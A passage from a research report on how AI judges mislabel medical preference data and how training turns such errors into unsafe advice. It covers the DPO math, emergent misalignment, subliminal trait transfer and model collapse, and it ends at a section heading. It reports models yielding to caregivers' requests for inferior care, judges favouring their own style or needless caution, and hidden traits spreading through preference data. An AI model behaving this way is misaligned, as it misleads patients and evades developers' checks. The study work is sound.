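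GPT-4 is now an old model. With a second base model, symptom-gathering fell only slightly, from 15.9% to 14.5%. HuatuoGPT's AI feedback instead encouraged follow-up questions. These results suggest that the judge's instructions matter a good deal.

The judge in the same experiment could also have favored its own style. Language models assign higher probability to text that resembles their own, and a judge may score such text higher for that reason. GPT-4 was comparing doctors' answers with those of ChatGPT, a closely related model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of familiar style from that of polish. The same doubt applies to the AMIE pairs in which the judge had written one of the answers. Jin and colleagues tried to limit this kind of bias by using Qwen models as evaluators while training DeepSeek models.

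Nghiem and colleagues found that Mistral-7B consistently gave its own replies higher safety ratings than GPT-4o-mini gave them. But Llama-8B erred towards caution on harmless requests, so models don't always overrate the safety of their own replies.

### Blind spots shared with the answer writer

A judge can't correct a mistake that it would make itself. Language models learn from much the same text, so the judge and the model that wrote the answers may lack the same fact. If both answers contain the resulting error, the preference label depends on something else, such as tone. If only one does, the judge may prefer that answer.

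*Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) uses a teacher model's answers to reduce racial and gender bias in another model. The teacher answers a medical question that has no demographic details. The model in training then answers the same question twice with details such as the patient's race added, and the method marks as better whichever answer is closer in meaning to the teacher's. This should make answers less dependent on the patient's race, but if the teacher is wrong, the method marks a correct answer as worse because it differs from the teacher's.

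A teacher model might suggest aspirin for a child's ear infection. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, and the usual choices are paracetamol or ibuprofen. An answer that recommended ibuprofen would then rank below one that repeated the teacher model's advice.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how much a judge's own knowledge matters, using 490 pairs of correct and false answers to questions drawn from medical research. The first rubric used generic criteria such as medical accuracy, so the judge had to rely on its own knowledge of the facts. The table gives the results for the 195 hardest pairs.

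| Judge and rubric | Correct answer scored higher | Tie | False answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, generic | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4.1, generic | 51.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, specific | 70.8% | 5.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1, specific | 77.4% | 3.6% | 19.0% |

With the generic rubric, the smaller judge favoured the false answer more often than the correct one. These pairs have the errors that are hardest to detect, so the rates don't apply to ordinary health questions. The specific rubric, which listed facts to check, nearly closed the gap between the two judges, but its generator had access to the research behind the correct answer. A model that writes a rubric for a new patient question won't have that research, so its rubric may leave out the same fact that the judge lacks.

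### Missing warnings and wrong numbers

Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the answer looks wrong. Someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask what to use for a sore knee. A clear answer might recommend ibuprofen, which is reasonable for many people but can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. A judge has to notice the warfarin, remember the interaction and see that the answer doesn't mention it. This is much easier if the rubric has a criterion for the interaction.

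Farrow and colleagues also tested rubrics physicians had written in advance. They took answers by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. Across 1,921 HealthBench pairs, the most common result was a tie. The original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the damaged version. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11, the rubrics did little better than chance.

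Ties were still the most common result when the team repeated the HealthBench test with two newer graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, so the main limit seems to be what the criteria cover.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, judged whether each inserted error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, with two reviewers reading each pair. The table shows eight of the 13 error types. Each type has only nine pairs, so small differences between rows mean little.

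| Inserted error | Reviews that found it could change care | Pairs on which the reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 100% |
| False reassurance | 100% | 100% |
| Omitted step or warning | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| Contraindicated drug | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| Needless urgent referral | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| Overconfidence | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Invented evidence | 50.0% | 22.2% |

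Errors in doses and thresholds were among those the rubrics caught least often, even though every reviewer considered them important. If only the fever threshold in the reply about the seven-week-old were changed, from 38 °C to 39 °C, the reply would still satisfy a criterion such as "recommends same-day assessment for fever in a young infant". But the parent, whose baby has a temperature of 38.4 °C, would conclude that there was no hurry.

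If a developer discards tied pairs when turning scores into labels, this removes the pairs that could have taught the model about doses. If the developer instead breaks ties with a secondary rule such as completeness, the label favors the answer that does better on that rule, whether or not its dose is right.

Looking up facts can help catch errors. The researchers had a program split answers into separate claims and search for evidence on each. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, it flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had established which of those claims were wrong. The test didn't cover omissions, such as missing warnings, which leave this kind of program with no claim to check.

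### Foreign and outdated guidelines

Medical advice depends on where the patient lives. Emergency numbers, over-the-counter medicines and blood-pressure categories differ between countries, and a judge may apply the rules most common in its training text or rubric. Hisada and colleagues give the example of a cough syrup whose Japanese version has different ingredients from the foreign one. If a translator changes only the product's name in a rubric criterion, a judge applying that criterion will penalise an accurate statement about the Japanese product.

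The team compared a machine translation of 79 HealthBench consultations with a version adapted by Japanese physicians, using answers from 18 models. Adapting the criteria changed 17.7% of verdicts on the criteria that differed, while rerunning the grader changed 7.3%. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so a developer looking only at overall scores could easily miss the problem.

GPT-5.5 drafted the criteria adapted for Japan, using web search and instructions to rely on authoritative Japanese sources. Specialists accepted its proposals for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. The model could evidently find the local rules when asked, so telling a judge which country the patient lives in and letting it look up the guidelines should prevent many of these errors.

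A judge can also favor outdated advice, since its training data may cover last year's guideline better than this year's. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for invented evidence, the judge often flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended. A correct answer that cites a new study could therefore lose to one that gives an older recommendation. This error is systematic, and it grows as a data set ages unless someone relabels the pairs.

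### False reassurance and needless referral

A medical answer can harm someone with chest pain by advising them to wait a few hours, or send someone with an ordinary tension headache to an emergency department unnecessarily. An AI judge needs a threshold for when an answer should recommend urgent care, but its instructions usually define that threshold only vaguely.

Clinicians agree much more about false reassurance than about needless referral. In Farrow's review, they were unanimous that false reassurance could change a patient's care, but agreed on fewer than half of the needless referrals. HealthBench's physicians also split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referral, which is more than average. Existing rubrics often covered false reassurance. When the researchers added a criterion specifically for needless urgent referral, it caught 86.4% of those errors.

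A judge without such a criterion will probably lean towards caution, because a missed emergency is a more obvious fault than an unnecessary trip to hospital. The extra medical tests that Dou's model learned to recommend are consistent with this, though some of those tests were appropriate. A group of physicians would apply a range of thresholds, but a single judge applies roughly the same one to every pair, so if it is too cautious, the whole dataset will favour too much caution.

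### Agreement with the user

People often say what answer they want, and an AI judge reads that request before it compares the answers. An answer that goes along with the request can seem more helpful. For example, a parent might ask for acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who spits up but is otherwise healthy. An answer that offers the medicine with caveats responds to the request more directly than one that explains why the baby doesn't need it.

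In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (October 2026) tested this tendency in models that give advice. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference material, with 150 each about older adults, children and animals. In conversations of up to five turns, a simulated caregiver either asked a neutral question or wanted a specific inferior option. GPT-6 Luna judged the advice, with access to the recommended action and the passages supporting it.

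The researchers counted only cases where a model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate. When the caregiver wanted the inferior option, the share of conversations that went wrong by the fifth turn rose by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol it rose from 3.9% to 33.9%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 from 19.3% to 70.2%. When the caregiver also stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's share reached 65.2%. The judge rated the potential harm as moderate or severe in at least 78% of the failures that occurred when the caregiver wanted the inferior option.

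Most models held firm in their first reply. Except for Qwen 3 8B, the smallest model, they went wrong in only 2.3 to 8.1% of these cases at that point, and the largest increase came after the first follow-up. A preference set of single questions and answers would therefore contain few examples of the problem. Whether the patient or a caregiver expressed the preference also made little difference.

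Two medical trainees independently reviewed 60 of the conversations about older adults and children. They agreed with each other on whether and when the advice first went wrong in 78.3% of cases, and the AI judge agreed with them about as often (80.0% with one and 73.3% with the other). But the sample included 30 neutral conversations chosen because the judge had found no fault in them, and each trainee found inappropriate advice in eight of those, including five that both flagged.

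Both trainees would have failed about one in six of the sampled conversations that the judge passed, even though the judge had been given the recommended action. Because the team sampled only conversations that had passed, the sample can show failures the judge missed but not conversations it wrongly failed. The sample is also small, and trainees are not specialists. The missed failures also affect the study's main result, because overlooking failures in neutral conversations makes the effect of the caregiver's preference look larger. The judge's ratings showed an increase of 46.7 points, while the trainees' ratings showed increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points, with margins of error that reached or included zero.

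Mishra and colleagues tested models giving advice, so their figures don't measure how often a judge favours agreement with the user when it compares two answers. Judges could plausibly do this, because they are usually the same kind of model and see the same request. A developer could measure it by showing a judge the same two answers with and without the user's stated preference and counting how many labels change.

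### What physician-level models change

There is strong evidence that current models match or beat physicians on many tests. OpenAI's panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of physicians, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work in which physicians preferred a model's answers to clinicians' on most measures. Newer models are stronger still. One could object that models' labels should therefore be at least as good as physicians' labels.

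This does weaken the case for having one hurried clinician label every pair. A current model probably knows the relevant medicine for a typical pair. If it would answer the fever question better than a general doctor, we can reasonably expect it to recognise the better of two answers too.

But writing a good answer is a different task from choosing between two others, because a model can stick to familiar advice when it writes but has to notice a single changed number when it judges. Strong models also produce pairs in which both answers are mostly right, so the label depends on small differences. The tests may miss some of the same errors, since many of the scores come from AI graders using rubrics. OpenAI's comparison avoids that problem because physicians did the rating, but an average over representative conversations doesn't show whether the labels on one topic, such as drug interactions,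 are reliable.

Clinicians who are no more accurate than the AI judge can still be useful reviewers if they make different mistakes. The two trainees agreed with GPT-6 Luna about as often as they agreed with each other, yet they found bad advice that it had approved. A second AI judge from another company might also find some of that advice at much lower cost, but only a comparison with clinicians can show which errors the two models share.

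## How wrong labels change the trained model

A wrong label affects patients only if training on it changes the model's answers. The formulas used in preference training show why random errors tend to average out, and how a much smaller number of errors on one topic can reverse the model's advice on that topic.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Preference training usually starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the answer with the higher score wins more often but not every time:

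P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / ( exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) ) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the question, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that question. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any difference in scores into a probability. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 2.2 wins about 90% of comparisons.

In RLHF, the reward model estimates r from the labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built on the fact that training a model on these scores has an exact ideal solution:

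π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that an ideally trained model gives answer y to question x. As before, π_ref is the fixed earlier copy's probability, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to that copy. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their scores. A separate reward model then becomes unnecessary. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair, which is the Aloe team's formula in fuller notation:

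L = −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The chosen answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and π_θ is the model in training, with θ standing for its adjustable weights.

Rafailov and colleagues show that a preference pair gets more weight in training when the model assigns a lower probability to the labeled preference. Suppose training has brought the model to a 90% preference for urgent answers on some topic. Another label favoring the urgent answer then has a weight of 0.1, while a label favoring the reassuring answer has a weight of 0.9 in the opposite direction. With nine urgent labels for every reassuring one, the two effects cancel out. Ideal training therefore settles where the model's preference matches the share of labels on each side, whether or not those labels are right.

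### Random errors weaken the preference

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, treat random label error as a coin toss that flips each label with probability e. Let p be the share of correct labels that would favour answer A. A noisy label favours A if the correct label did and escaped flipping, or if the correct label favoured B and the toss flipped it:

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

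If the correct preference for the better answer is p = 0.9 and the judge flips a share e = 0.1 of the labels, the resulting preference is 0.82. This is weaker, but it still favors the better answer as long as the judge flips fewer than half the labels.

A developer can make up for the lost strength with more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate, e. The bound grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for error-free labels therefore takes about 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% random error, four times as many at 25% and 25 times as many at 40%. Machine labels are cheap, so developers using synthetic data can often afford the extra pairs.

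How quickly wrong labels reduce accuracy also depends on the answer pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on data about two behaviours and flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels. For one behaviour, the positive and negative examples lay far apart in the model's internal representation, and accuracy stayed fairly high until the noise was heavy. For the other, they lay close together, and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. Neither behaviour was medical, but if the result carries over to health advice, pairs that differ only in a dose or a fever threshold are probably among the most vulnerable to wrong labels, because the two answers are nearly the same text.

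Wrong labels also reduced performance in a health-related experiment. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports a task in which researchers switched labels at two noise levels, 0.3 and 0.6, and every method did worse as the noise rose. DPO-PRO, a noise-resistant variant, did slightly worse than the usual methods at the lower level and better at the higher one, so using it slightly reduces performance when most labels are right. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which presents the same variant, adds that more data is unlikely to settle preferences that are themselves uncertain.

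### Four hundred wrong labels out of 100,000

Suppose a set of 100,000 preference pairs includes 500 about atypical heart-attack symptoms. In one pair, a 58-year-old woman describes nausea, an aching jaw and unusual tiredness. One answer blames indigestion and suggests an antacid, and the other tells her to call an ambulance. The urgent answer is right in all 500 pairs, but the AI judge labels the reassuring one as better in 400, perhaps because it reads as calmer and more complete.

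Those 400 labels are 0.4% of the set. The table compares them with random errors on 10% of all pairs, assuming the judge makes no other mistakes.

| | Random errors on 10% of pairs | Errors on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the whole set | 10,000 | 400 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 90% | 99.6% |
| Labels for the urgent answer in the 500 heart-attack pairs | About 450 | 100 |
| Preference at the ideal optimum on this topic | 90% for the urgent answer | 80% for the reassuring answer |

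The judge with 25 times fewer errors teaches the more dangerous lesson, and the trained model's average test score would hardly register it.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the odds between two answers after ideal training. It multiplies the starting odds by (share / (1 − share)) to the power 1/β, where the share is the proportion of labels for the first answer. Here the share for the reassuring answer is 0.8, so share / (1 − share) is 4. With β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO work, the power is 10, so the starting odds are multiplied by 4 to the 10th, or 1,048,576. A model that began by favouring the urgent answer 99 to 1 would end up favouring the reassuring one by more than 10,000 to 1.

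The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the factor is only 16, and the urgent answer would still lead by about 6 to 1. The calculation also treats the 500 pairs as 500 labels for a single comparison. If the model fitted each pair separately, it would have only one label per comparison, and the ideal odds would have no upper limit.

Methods for handling noisy labels offer little protection here. *PORT* (2026) groups many of them into three families, which soften every label, use a reward model to discard doubtful pairs, or give suspicious pairs less weight. In the heart-attack stratum, the 100 correct labels are the minority, so a method that discounts unusual pairs may discount the correct ones. A reward model that makes the same error as the judge would not flag the 400 wrong labels. Correcting for the overall error rate doesn't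 help either. If a developer entered the true rate of 0.4% into Ray Chowdhury's corrected loss, the ideal preference for the reassuring answer would rise from 80% to 80.2%.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most methods for handling wrong labels never reverse them. It proposes a way to do so, but any automatic correction still needs some evidence about which answer is right.

### Why real training stops short

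Real models stay far below a factor of a million because developers stop training after a limited number of steps, often a single pass through the data. Each preference pair also changes the model less once the model ranks the two responses as the label does.

*MedLLM* applied DPO to medical exam questions with β = 0.1. Before training, the model and its fixed copy were identical, so the loss on every pair was log 2, or 0.693. After 2,000 steps, the average loss on held-out pairs had fallen only to 0.661. For a pair with exactly that loss, training has changed the odds by a factor of about 1.9. Individual pairs can differ a lot from the average, and this model is tiny, but the gap between 1.9 and a million is too large for either to explain.

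Chen and colleagues found a similar shortfall in larger, general models. Four open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one only 53 or 54% of the time, after adjusting for length. Ideal training would typically have reached 73 to 98%. They also found that DPO seldom reverses a ranking that the starting model already has. If a health advice model strongly favours calling an ambulance before preference training, 400 wrong labels will probably leave that ranking in place. The same tendency makes it harder for correct labels to fix a wrong ranking in the starting model.

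A much smaller change can still hurt people. Suppose a model favors the urgent answer over the reassuring one at odds of 20 to 1, so that about 5% of users with these symptoms receive the reassuring answer. If training cuts the odds by a factor of 4, to 5 to 1, that share rises to about 17%, even though the model still ranks the two answers correctly.

### How related pairs repair or spread the error

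Every preference pair adjusts weights that also affect answers on other topics, so correct labels on topics close to heart attacks can counteract the error. Thousands of pairs about crushing chest pain, stroke or sudden breathlessness may teach the model to send people with possible emergencies to hospital. If the model connects nausea and jaw pain with those cases, it may give the right advice despite the 400 wrong labels.

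The model might connect the wrongly labelled cases with indigestion and tiredness, for which the preference data rightly favours reassurance. The correct labels on those topics would then reinforce the mistake. The wrong labels could also make the model more likely to reassure users about ordinary chest pain. Counting labels can't predict which will happen, because the outcome depends on which cases the model treats as similar.

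The best evidence that training errors affect answers on unrelated topics comes from medical data, though under much harsher conditions than a 0.4% error rate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate incorrect health advice. The model then also gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. In a second experiment, a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in health and three other fields, and misalignment again appeared in many of the fields. This experiment is closer to AI feedback because the model received only scores. But the researchers built the grader to reward errors, whereas an ordinary AI judge rewards them by accident and far less often.

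Mixing in good data can hide the effects of bad data without removing them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient and harmless recipes for other dishes. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but they gave some when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes. A health advice model could likewise pass a general safety test and give bad advice only when a user mentions a particular symptom, such as jaw pain.

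Correcting bad training examples works better than deleting them, at least when a model learns by imitation. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chat examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions after different repairs to the data.

| Change to the training data | Misaligned answers |
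|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter of the bad advice | 26.8% |
| Delete that quarter and add correct answers to other medical questions | 23.1% |
| Correct that quarter | 19.5% |
| Delete half of the bad advice | 26.3% |
| Correct half of the bad advice | 14.1% |

Good answers to other medical questions fixed part of the problem, which supports the hope that neighbouring pairs can help. When Epifano corrected a quarter of the bad advice, answers to new medical questions also improved, by 17.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the same quarter improved them by 4.5 points. Standard medical exam tests did not detect these changes, since scores stayed within one point of the original model's while the judged quality of the medical advice varied by more than 50 points.

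For the heart-attack example, this suggests reversing the 400 labels once clinicians have found them, instead of deleting the pairs. Reversal would give 500 correct pairs, compared with 100 after deletion. The evidence from preference data is less clear. Epifano cites a general experiment in which reversing the labels of the most influential pairs reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting the pairs did, but only at the largest of three sizes tested.

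Some wrong examples also do more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to individual training examples and concludes that sorting them into harmful and harmless is too simple. 400 is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

### Over-optimization of a flawed reward

RLHF and RLAIF add their own risk because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Training pushes the health advice model towards the answers that score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. Over-optimization occurs when the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

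If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, that answer would win 62% of comparisons with an equally good one. This error is small, but with β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the overrated answer by exp(5), or about 150. If the reward model had learned from the 400 wrong labels, the health advice model could learn to give replies even more soothing than any in the data set. The penalty for moving away from the starting copy limits how far it can go, but applies equally to good and bad changes.

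*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives some medical evidence that scores and clinical quality can diverge. The study used 8,201 treatment records from a Chinese hospital. The model drafts diagnoses and treatment plans for specialists, so it isn't a health advice model, and its preferred answers came from real records rather than an AI judge.

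The team first trained the model by supervised fine-tuning and then tried further methods, including DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), on 1,678 selected cases. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from those that score above the group's average. The GRPO reward counted matches with the record on four items: the type of infertility, the treatment, the drug regimen and the starting dose. It didn't cover the written reasoning.

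| Version | Average accuracy on three main decisions | Initial diagnosis at least partly right | Chosen as best by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 76.7% | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| With DPO | 76.0% | 41.3% | Not rated |
| With GRPO | 77.1% | 89.4% | 26.2% |
| Physicians' original decisions | Used as the reference | Used as the reference | 22.7% |

The clinicians judged 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. They rated the GRPO version slightly lower for reasoning (4.08 against 4.17 out of 5) and for the feasibility of its plans (4.09 against 4.21). They saw no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, and they found fewer invented or irrelevant details in the GRPO version's answers. Liu and colleagues think the reward improved final answers but did not keep the reasoning from drifting. They mention over-optimization as another possible cause, and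 the experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

GRPO's results improved for treatments that include genetic testing of embryos but worsened for those in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have chosen GRPO and missed both this decline and the clinicians' preference.

Every DPO training pair marked the hospital record as better than the fine-tuned model's own answer, yet the clinicians chose that model's answers more than twice as often as the original decisions. The training cases were harder than average, so the record may have been better in most of them. But the set also included 300 cases in which the model had chosen the right treatment and regimen, and DPO still treated its answer as the worse one. This may have contributed to the collapse in diagnostic performance. Liu and colleagues instead blame long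 answers that shared much of their text, which would dilute the signal from the part that differed.

### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

A clinician could recognise each of the 400 heart-attack errors by reading the pair. Subliminal learning is harder to spot, because a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the original 2025 experiments, researchers told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student then often named cats as its favourite animal.

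Later work suggests that this form of the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards. The figure after training was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It had been reliable in OpenAI's models, but the researchers couldn't examine those because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning procedure.

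Preference data may carry traits more robustly. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026), researchers started with ordinary preference pairs from a public dataset and kept those that best matched a hidden instruction, according to a teacher model's probabilities. The selected pairs looked unrelated to the instruction. Yet every student model trained on them with DPO became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction, than when trained on a random selection. This happened even when the student and teacher were different models.

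The researchers chose those pairs on purpose. A developer who filters synthetic pairs by a model's scores might accidentally make a weaker selection of the same kind, though the researchers didn't test this. They did test a way to detect the trait, which is to search for a written instruction that makes an untrained model agree with the labels. If such a search on a health data set returned something like "always reassure the patient", it would alert the developer to a problem that can't be seen in any single pair.

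Labels can carry a trait even when the answers are neutral. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), one Qwen model wrote number sequences and another, told to love a certain animal, supplied the preference labels. The researchers used DPO to train one student on those labels and another on the reversed labels. The student trained on the original labels leaned more towards the animal than the other student did on 96% of test questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

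That judge used the internal probabilities of each sequence. When Magistrali and colleagues had a judge choose between two answers in words, as most AI judges do, the effect was much weaker and often went in the opposite direction. None of these experiments involved medical traits, so ordinary errors like the 400 wrong labels remain the better-supported concern.

### Repeated rounds

Developers increasingly repeat preference training, with fresh answers in each round. If they also replace the fixed copy with the latest model, as the Aloe team did between chunks of data, the penalty keeps the model close to its most recent version rather than the original. Small shifts can then compound, so that five rounds that each double the odds of the reassuring answer raise them 32-fold.

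The risk is greater when a model also labels the data for its own successor. A judge that prefers the reassuring answer in 400 of 500 pairs may train a successor that prefers it in 450, and nothing in the next round corrects this. Repeated rounds can also make a model's answers less varied, an effect called model collapse, but a wrong preference can grow even if the answers stay varied. In a medical example of how quickly this can happen, Meditron-8B learned to be excessively cautious from one round of its own judgments.

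Bias doesn't always grow over repeated rounds, though. When Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round with the same biased judge, the trait became stronger in students that imitated the preferred sequences, but under DPO the overall effect shrank for all three animals. For cats, the gap between normal and reversed labels fell from 13.3 to 8.2. Keeping the same judge does stop its standards from drifting, but a judge that misreads heart-attack symptoms will repeat that error in every round.

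## Documented failures and what each one shows

In most of the experiments on wrong labels, researchers knew where the errors were because they had put them there. Once a product is in use, someone has to notice bad advice and then trace it to its cause. Few public accounts trace the cause, and those that do involve other kinds of training data or no harm to patients.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments to doctors. The Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center agreed in 2012 to train it, and IBM began selling it in Asia a few years later. In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, presented slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The slides became public a year later through STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe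 and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

IBM trained Watson on what it called synthetic cases, by which it meant patients that doctors at the cancer center had made up. By July 2017, the eight sets ranged from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many Watson needed. One or two doctors per cancer taught it which treatment to recommend, so it learned their own preferences, which sometimes differed from national guidelines.

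One slide described a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about fatal bleeding and that doctors shouldn't give to such a patient. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this recommendation came from IBM's testing and never reached a real patient. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the slides. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, wrote that no patients were harmed, but the lack of any mention in internal slides can't establish that.

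IBM told Morris that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" and pointed to 11 software releases in the past year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers. The cancer center defended the invented cases, arguing that old patient records reflect old standards of care and that invented cases can cover a wider range of treatments. Both reasons are sensible, and the second resembles the argument that synthetic preference data can cover uncommon conditions.

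Customers and IBM's medical specialists noticed the bad recommendations by reading them. IBM's published studies had measured how often Watson agreed with oncologists, and Norden's slides criticised the studies' design for making negative findings unlikely. IBM executives were telling customers that Watson had learned from real patients, so a hospital that doubted a recommendation had little reason to suspect that it reflected one or two doctors' opinions about invented patients.

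By the definition used here, Watson had no oversight gap, because specialists wrote the cases and chose the treatments. Their involvement was not enough, since the system repeated their departures from the guidelines and IBM sold it anyway. Using a single AI judge concentrates opinion in a similar way, because the same model judges every pair about a given disease. If two oncologists reviewed a few hundred of those pairs, someone else would still need to compare their choices with the guidelines.

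The evidence is limited because STAT saw only parts of the slides and gave no error rate. Watson also learned from recommended treatments, not preference pairs, so the case resembles fully synthetic preference data only in that both rely on few sources of judgment.

### Model collapse in medical text

Models trained on text generated by earlier models can gradually lose whatever was rare in the original data, a failure called model collapse. It became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training on synthetic data could severely degrade later models.

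*Position* (2025), a critique of this research, found eight different definitions of model collapse in use. It also called many prominent experiments unrealistic because they delete all earlier data after each round, so that every new model learns only from its predecessor's output. The dispute has since been largely about how much real data remains in the training data.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, kept the amount of training text fixed and varied the number of models that wrote it. When all the text was synthetic, using several models instead of one slowed the decline slightly. When half of it was real, the number of models made no difference. The share of synthetic text mattered far more than the variety of its sources. This suggests that using several models to write answers, as ProMedical's developers did, is a poor substitute for real material.

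The most detailed medical test is in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on real clinical text, had it write synthetic text, trained the next model only on that text, and continued for four generations. Each generation started from the same original model, so the decline the paper reports came from the data, not from accumulated training. No clinician corrected anything between generations.

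| Measure | At the start | After repeated training |
|---|---|---|
| Different words in radiology reports | 12,078 | About 200 |
| Different medical terms in clinical notes | 656 | 222 |
| False reassurance in chest X-ray reports | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| Share of a discharge summary that physicians had to rewrite | 56.8% | 87.6% |

False reassurance here means reporting no acute findings for an X-ray that showed a critical condition. The model that wrote these reports was given real X-rays in every generation, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic, but it still drifted towards a few stock phrases.

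An automated check could have missed the decline. When the team repeated the experiment with a larger model and notes about glaucoma patients, terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became much rarer. The vocabulary still grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, which a test of variety would have recorded as an improvement, but many of the new words had nothing to do with eye disease.

Adding real reports slowed the loss, while adding more synthetic ones didn't prevent it. When a quarter of the data was real, filtering out poor synthetic reports left the model with 93 different words, compared with 43 without filtering. He et al. conclude that combining real data with filtering preserves diversity effectively. That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment, because 93 words are too few to describe the range of findings on chest X-rays.

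These models were trained to imitate whole documents, whereas preference training adjusts how a capable model chooses between answers and usually penalizes it for moving too far from its starting point. A developer who generates one preference set and uses it once does not recreate the conditions for collapse. The conditions are more similar if each round's model also writes the questions for the next round. Unusual presentations, such as a heart attack that begins with jaw pain, could then become rarer in the data with every round, even if the judge labelled all the remaining pairs correctly.

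### The GPT-4o rollback

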